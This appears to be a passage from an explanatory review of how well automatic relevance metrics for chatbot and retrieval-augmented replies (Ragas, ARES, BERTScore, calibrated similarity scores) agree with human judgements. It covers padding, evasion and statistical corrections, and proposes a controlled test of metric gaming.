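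Some of the difficulties probably carry over to chatbots because they concern how a reply relates to its question. A vague reply on the right subject is harder to classify than an open refusal, whoever wrote it. Cautious wording can also make a real answer look evasive, and chatbots often hedge. But these errors may occur at quite different rates, because politicians and executives have reputations to protect and often speak at length, while a museum chatbot usually writes a few sentences.

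One advantage of testing a chatbot is that the developer can control what information it receives. Suppose the developer gives it the visitor's question twice, once with the museum's timetable among its documents and once without. If the chatbot gives Reply D when it has the timetable, it has withheld an available answer. If it gives Reply D only when the timetable is missing, it should have said that it didn't have the information. The relevance score would be the same in both cases, but the developer would need to fix different problems.

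A relevance judge needs its own test that includes direct answers, evasive replies and admissions of ignorance for the same questions. The test should also include a few replies with no content, because LLM graders sometimes accept them.

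## How closely do automatic scores follow human judgements?

How closely automatic scores follow human judgements depends on what researchers asked people to judge and which replies those people saw. Few published comparisons use human ratings of relevance alone. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which combines several LLM judges, was intended to measure the relevance of replies from systems that fetch documents. It measured the relevance of the fetched documents instead, because human ratings of the replies' relevance were "not readily available".

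### The original Ragas validation

In a 2023 test, Es and colleagues paired ChatGPT's normal answers with deliberately incomplete ones. They used 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which were too recent for the model to have seen in training. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and based its normal answer on the page's introduction. Two annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair and settled disagreements by discussion.

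Ragas gave the higher relevance score to the answer annotators chose in 78% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The equivalent figure for faithfulness was 95%. Es and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the two answers often differing only subtly in relevance.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the annotators agreed with each other about 90% of the time, so people could usually see the difference. The faithfulness test was also easier, because its worse answers came from ChatGPT without the page, responding to questions about events it had no information about. The metric's design may also contribute. A model can sometimes reconstruct the whole question from an incomplete answer, and then the omission doesn't lower the score.

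The sample was small, too. With 50 pairs, a result of 78% is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 87%.

### Checking the steps with telecom experts

A metric can also go wrong in ways that a single agreement figure doesn't show. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) used 715 test questions about mobile network standards. Ragas scores had conflicted with those of their experts, so they changed the software to save its intermediate results and had these checked by hand.

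Some of the questions the model guessed from an answer were trivial paraphrases, and others were wrong. The larger problem was that the cosine similarity in the last step depended heavily on the embedding model. The table gives the average relevance scores for answers written by the same model, Mistral-7B.

| Embedding model | Right passage fetched | Wrong passage fetched |
|---|---|---|
| BGE, as published | 0.78 | 0.74 |
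| BGE, adapted to telecom | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| LLM-Embedder, as published | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LLM-Embedder, adapted to telecom | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The embedding model also chose the passage, so the answers weren't identical from row to row. But each embedding model fetched the right passage for roughly 500 of the 715 questions, so differences in retrieval can hardly explain why the average scores range from 0.55 to 0.90. A team that required an average of 0.75 would pass or fail the system depending on the embedding model.

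A wrong passage often leads to a wrong answer, but a wrong answer can still be relevant, so the small gap between the two columns is not a fault in itself.

Roychowdhury and colleagues concluded that the relevance score was relatively unreliable to interpret. However, their experts marked whether answers were correct, not whether they were relevant, so the study did not measure how well the relevance score agreed with human judgements of relevance. When the study's factual correctness score was above 0.7, the experts judged Mistral's answer correct 87% of the time.

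### Ranking 28 systems on patients' questions

*Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay. Three medical students judged whether each of the 2,800 answers addressed the question. An answer got "yes" if it was full, direct and explicit, and "partially" if it was incomplete or only implied. On that scale, museum reply A would get "yes", C "partially" and D "no".

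The study's "relevance" metrics measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text, rather than how relevant it is to the question. One reference was an answer written by a clinician. The other combined the question with the essential sentences from the patient's clinical notes. The researchers ranked the systems by each metric and by the students' judgements, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

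| Metric | Reference text | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (compares word embeddings) | clinician's answer | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-1 (counts shared words) | clinician's answer | 0.44 |
| AlignScore (checks factual consistency) | clinician's answer | 0.39 |
| BLEU (counts shared phrases) | notes and question | −0.39 |
| SARI (compares added, kept and deleted words) | notes and question | −0.40 |

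Soni and Demner-Fushman describe the automated rankings as a close match. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.56 means that BERTScore ordered 78% of the 378 possible pairs of systems correctly. This makes BERTScore useful for a first selection among many systems but risky for choosing between two.

The negative correlations are more informative about relevance. BERTScore's correlation with human judgements went from positive to negative when the reference changed from the clinician's answer to the notes and question. Answers that resembled the notes did tend to use evidence from them, so systems that copied the notes probably scored well without answering the question.

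In one case, a relative asked whether an 88-year-old patient had needed the antibiotics she received. One of the worst-rated replies said she was given antibiotics during her stay "because there is no information available" about whether they were necessary. Its opening words nearly match those of the clinician's answer, so a metric that counts shared words would give it some credit.

All three students chose the same label for only 40% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.35. Yet ranking the systems by one judgement per answer gave nearly the same order as using all three (tau = 0.96). This figure is inflated because the one judgement was also among the three, but most of the disagreement evidently averaged out over 100 answers per system. A metric can likewise rank systems fairly well and still score individual answers unreliably.

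### Newer tests of relevance itself

*ragR* (2026) introduces a version of Ragas for the programming language R and compares its relevance scores with human ratings. Two annotators rated 90 answers, 30 each about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. An answer received 1 if it directly provided what the question asked for, 0.5 if it was incomplete, indirect or contained substantial irrelevant material, and 0 if it was unrelated, vague or evasive. They were instructed to ignore correctness, so their ratings measure relevance in nearly the narrow sense, except that they also penalise padding.

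The researchers rounded the automatic scores to the same three values. The table compares them with the human ratings. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts a disagreement between 0.5 and 1 half as much as one between 0 and 1.

| Source of questions | Annotators agreed with each other | Metric agreed with annotators | Weighted kappa, metric and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 100% | 90% | 0 |
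| Policy brief | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| *Alice* | 97% | 82% | −0.07 |

*ragR* describes this agreement as strong, based on another coefficient that stays high when nearly all ratings are the same. But both annotators gave full marks to all 60 answers about the first two documents and to nearly all the answers about *Alice*. A program that gave every answer a 1 would have agreed with the annotators more closely than the metric did on all three documents.

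The metric marked down 9 of the 60 answers that both people considered fully relevant, a false alarm rate of 15%. The test shows almost nothing about whether the metric catches bad replies, because it included so few. For *Alice*, the annotators and the metric marked down entirely different answers. The researchers also left out questions that the documents couldn't answer, since Ragas gives "I don't know" a score of 0 by rule.

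Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, avoided the shortage of bad replies by having people compare replies instead of marking them. They recruited 420 people to compare 1,352 pairs of replies on 65 topics, with five people judging each pair. Participants chose which reply better answered the query and, in separate questions, which covered more aspects, which went into more detail and which was better overall.

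This lets researchers check whether people who prefer a detailed reply also think it answers the query better. Gienapp and colleagues found human comparisons reliable and cost-effective relative to GPT-4o's. However, they asked both their writers and GPT-4o to aim for about 250 words, so the replies are a poor test of padding.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which *ARES* uses to correct its classifier's pass rates, also shows how uncertain the corrected figure is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate of an average as

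$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{f}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - y_i)$$

The first term is the judge's average verdict on *N* unlabelled replies. The second is its average error on *n* labelled ones, where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the judge's verdict and *y*<sub>i</sub> the human one. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

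where the two σ² terms are the variances of the judge's errors and of its verdicts.

In the earlier example, correction lowered the classifier's pass rate on 5,000 unlabelled replies from 80% to 74%. The average error would be 6 points if, of the 150 labelled replies, the classifier passed 12 that people rejected and rejected 3 that people passed. The variance of the errors would then be 15/150 − 0.06², or about 0.096, and the variance of the classifier's verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16.

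| Method | Estimate | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±1.1 |
| 150 human labels alone | 72% | ±7.2 |
| Judge corrected with the labels | 74% | ±5.1 |

The judge alone gives by far the smallest margin of error, but its estimate is too high. Correcting it is worthwhile because human labels alone would need about 300 replies to reach a margin of 5.1 points. The bias also matters for comparisons. In simulations from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that didn't exist, while the corrected tests kept such errors at the intended rate.

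The method helps only if the judge is reasonably accurate. If the judge had disagreed with people on 45 of the 150 replies instead of 15, with the same average error, the margin would have been 8.8 points, wider than without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a version of the method that adjusts the judge's weight according to its accuracy. Very small samples remain a problem, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum of 15 labelled items.

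*ARES* was tested on nine artificial systems per dataset, in which 70% to 90% of the replies were good. With 300 human labels, its relevance rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 with the true order over six datasets, compared with 0.79 for Ragas. Most of that lead came from the trained classifier. The correction based on the human labels left the order unchanged on three datasets, and on each of the other three it correctly ordered one more of the 36 pairs of systems. The bad replies were answers taken from elsewhere in the same Wikipedia article or from a random article, so the test didn't cover padding or evasion.

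The formula assumes that the labelled and unlabelled replies come from the same source. That assumption fails if a developer measures the judge's error on one version of a chatbot and applies the correction to a padded version. The correction subtracts the same 6 points from both versions' scores, so any advantage the judge gave to padding remains. The developer needs new labels for the padded version.

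*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects an LLM judge's stated confidence in each individual choice between two replies. It adjusts confidence separately for different groups of verdicts, such as those favouring the longer reply, where the judge may be overconfident. In tests on several sets of human preferences, the method improved the judge's accuracy and reduced bias even in groups that nobody had specified.

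### Calibrating a similarity score

*Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different solution for banks, whose regulators may not accept the use of one opaque model to evaluate another. The method starts from a simple score and uses human labels to interpret it.

The score splits the question and the reply into sentences. Each sentence *a*<sub>i</sub> of the reply gets its highest cosine similarity to any sentence *q*<sub>j</sub> of the question, and the score averages these over the *k* sentences:

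$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, q_j)$$

A developer can also weight the sentences, or take the minimum if every sentence has to be relevant. With the similarities used earlier for the museum replies, averaging gives A 0.6, D 0.5 and C 0.4. B's sentences score 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, for an average of 0.375. Averaging penalizes padding so heavily that B, the padded answer, ranks below the evasion.

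The next step is to fit a curve, such as a logistic regression, that turns each score into the probability that a person would call the reply relevant. Conformal prediction, the final step, uses a separate labelled sample to decide when that probability is too uncertain to act on. For each labelled reply, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the curve gave to the human label. For 90% confidence, it then finds the value that about 90% of these numbers don't exceed. If that value is 0.65, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.35.

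| Reply | Score | Probability of "relevant" | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 0.60 | 0.75 | relevant |
| D (hours vary) | 0.50 | 0.60 | both |
| C (staff off) | 0.40 | 0.43 | both |
| B (closed, plus three facts) | 0.375 | 0.39 | both |
| E (I don't know) | 0.10 | 0.09 | not relevant |
| F (Lyon's rivers) | 0.02 | 0.05 | not relevant |

These probabilities are invented for illustration. Calibration sensibly sends B, C and D to a person, but it can't improve their order because the calibrated probability always rises with the original score. If that score ranks an evasion above an answer, the calibrated probability does too.

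The 90% target applies to replies as a whole, so if 5% of replies are evasions, the method could misjudge all of them and still exceed the target. Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the procedure with groundedness, which is close to faithfulness, and do not report how well it agrees with human judgements of relevance.

### What an agreement figure can hide

Both corrections treat human labels as the truth, although people are biased too. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons, people favoured detailed replies over concise ones at least as strongly as the LLM judge did. Suppose the two replies in each of 100 pairs are equally relevant, and people choose the longer one in 70 pairs. A metric that only counts words would agree with them 70% of the time. A correction based on those labels would build a preference for length into the metric instead of removing it.

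Rare failures barely affect a metric's average accuracy. Suppose a test has 980 ordinary replies and 20 evasions, and a metric judges 90% of the ordinary replies correctly but gets every evasion wrong. Its accuracy is 88.2%. A metric that did equally well on ordinary replies and also caught every evasion would score 90.2%. Few developers would choose between tools based on a difference of two points.

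Many labels also measure more than relevance. Brabant had two people rate 96 answers from a telecommunications company's chatbot from 1 to 5. An answer got 5 if it was factual and relevant with the right amount of detail, and 4 if it was factual but lacked something useful or contained too much unimportant detail. "I don't know" got 3 when the answer was available, a wrong answer got 2, and an off-topic answer got 1. An unhelpful admission therefore scored higher than a direct but wrong answer. A metric could match these scores well by detecting errors, even if it ignored padding.

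The information-gain score matched votes for the better conversation 84% of the time on MT-Bench, but those votes combine even more qualities. Warstadt and Agha's raters judged helpfulness, which is closer to relevance but not the same. Gienapp and colleagues asked separate questions partly because, in earlier work they cite, a single overall judgement gave too little weight to factuality and consistency.

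Brabant points out that a metric could correlate with human ratings even if it ignored the reply and only estimated how hard the question is, because systems do better on easy questions. Yet such a metric would give every system the same score. Something like this may have happened in his own experiment, where one document retrieval metric had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers. That seems too high for retrieval quality alone to explain. Comparing several replies to the same question removes this problem, and Brabant recommends including at least two systems.

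Disagreement between raters limits how good a metric can look. The limit isn't simply their agreement with each other, because averaging two ratings cancels some of the noise. If two raters' errors are independent and equally large, and their ratings have a correlation of *r*, the highest correlation a perfect metric could have with their average is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

Brabant used the correlation between his two raters, 0.85, as an estimate of the best possible result, but by this formula a perfect metric could reach 0.96. In Shomee and colleagues' study of natural hazards, the two raters' correlation was only 0.22, which puts the limit at about 0.60. Their metric's correlation of 0.33 is therefore better judged against 0.60 than against the raters' 0.22 or awholly perfect 1. Disagreement between annotators also limits the scoring of evasion, since annotators of political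 interviews reached a kappa of only 0.48 on its nine types.

Researchers can also blame subjectivity for errors that come from the metric itself. *RAGXplain* (2025) attributes a moderate tau of 0.65 for answer relevancy to the task's inherent subjectivity. It takes the small average error, 0.09, as a sign that disagreements are minor and not systematic. But a metric that systematically scored every reply 0.09 too high would have the same average error.

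### A direct test of gaming

A direct test would start with a set of questions and a short, correct answer to each. The researchers would then make controlled changes to each answer:

- repeat the answer in different words
- add a true sentence on an unrelated subject
- add true facts about the subject that don't help with the question
- add a fact that the person asking would probably want
- replace the answer with a vague remark on the subject
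- replace it with "I don't know"

Human raters and metrics would both compare each changed reply with the original. The raters would judge separately which reply better answers the question and which contains more unnecessary material. Some raters should see each reply alone, because padding is unusually easy to notice in a side-by-side comparison.

The useful result is the difference between the metric's preferences and people's for one kind of change:

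$$\text{gaming gap} = P(\text{metric prefers changed}) - P(\text{people prefer changed})$$

If a metric scores the padded version higher in 60% of pairs and people prefer it in 25%, the gap is 35 percentage points. The gap is zero if the metric scores versions with helpful additions higher just as often as people prefer them. Both percentages only count which version is preferred or scored higher, so the metric and the people don't need a common scale. Ties should count as half a preference for each version.

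Such a test is affordable, since Gienapp and colleagues' judgements cost about 6 cents each. A study with 200 questions, six changes to each reply, five raters per pair and two judgements from each rater on each pair would need 12,000 judgements. These would cost about $720, not counting the separate ratings and the work of writing the replies. Raters should also decide which additions are useful, because if the people who wrote the replies decided this, the test would measure agreement with them.

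Several studies already contain parts of this design:

| Study | Controlled change | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Es and colleagues | answer made incomplete | relevance |
| *ARES* | answer swapped for another | nothing new, since the swap set the label |
| Ghafari and colleagues | repetition and filler added | concision |
| Hu and colleagues | more or less detail requested | overall preference |
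| Soumik | answer expanded without new facts | nothing, since a tie counted as correct |
| He and colleagues | three kinds of padding added | nothing |
| Gienapp and colleagues | none | relevance, detail and overall quality, separately |

Es and colleagues provide the closest human evidence, because their annotators judged relevance on pairs of answers that differed by design, but the difference came from removing material, whereas padding adds it. He and colleagues came closest to testing padding, but they measured only how their own score changed. Running several metrics on their padded replies, and asking people Gienapp and colleagues' questions about those replies, would supply much of the missing evidence. New replies would still be needed to test evasion and facts that are on topic but useless.
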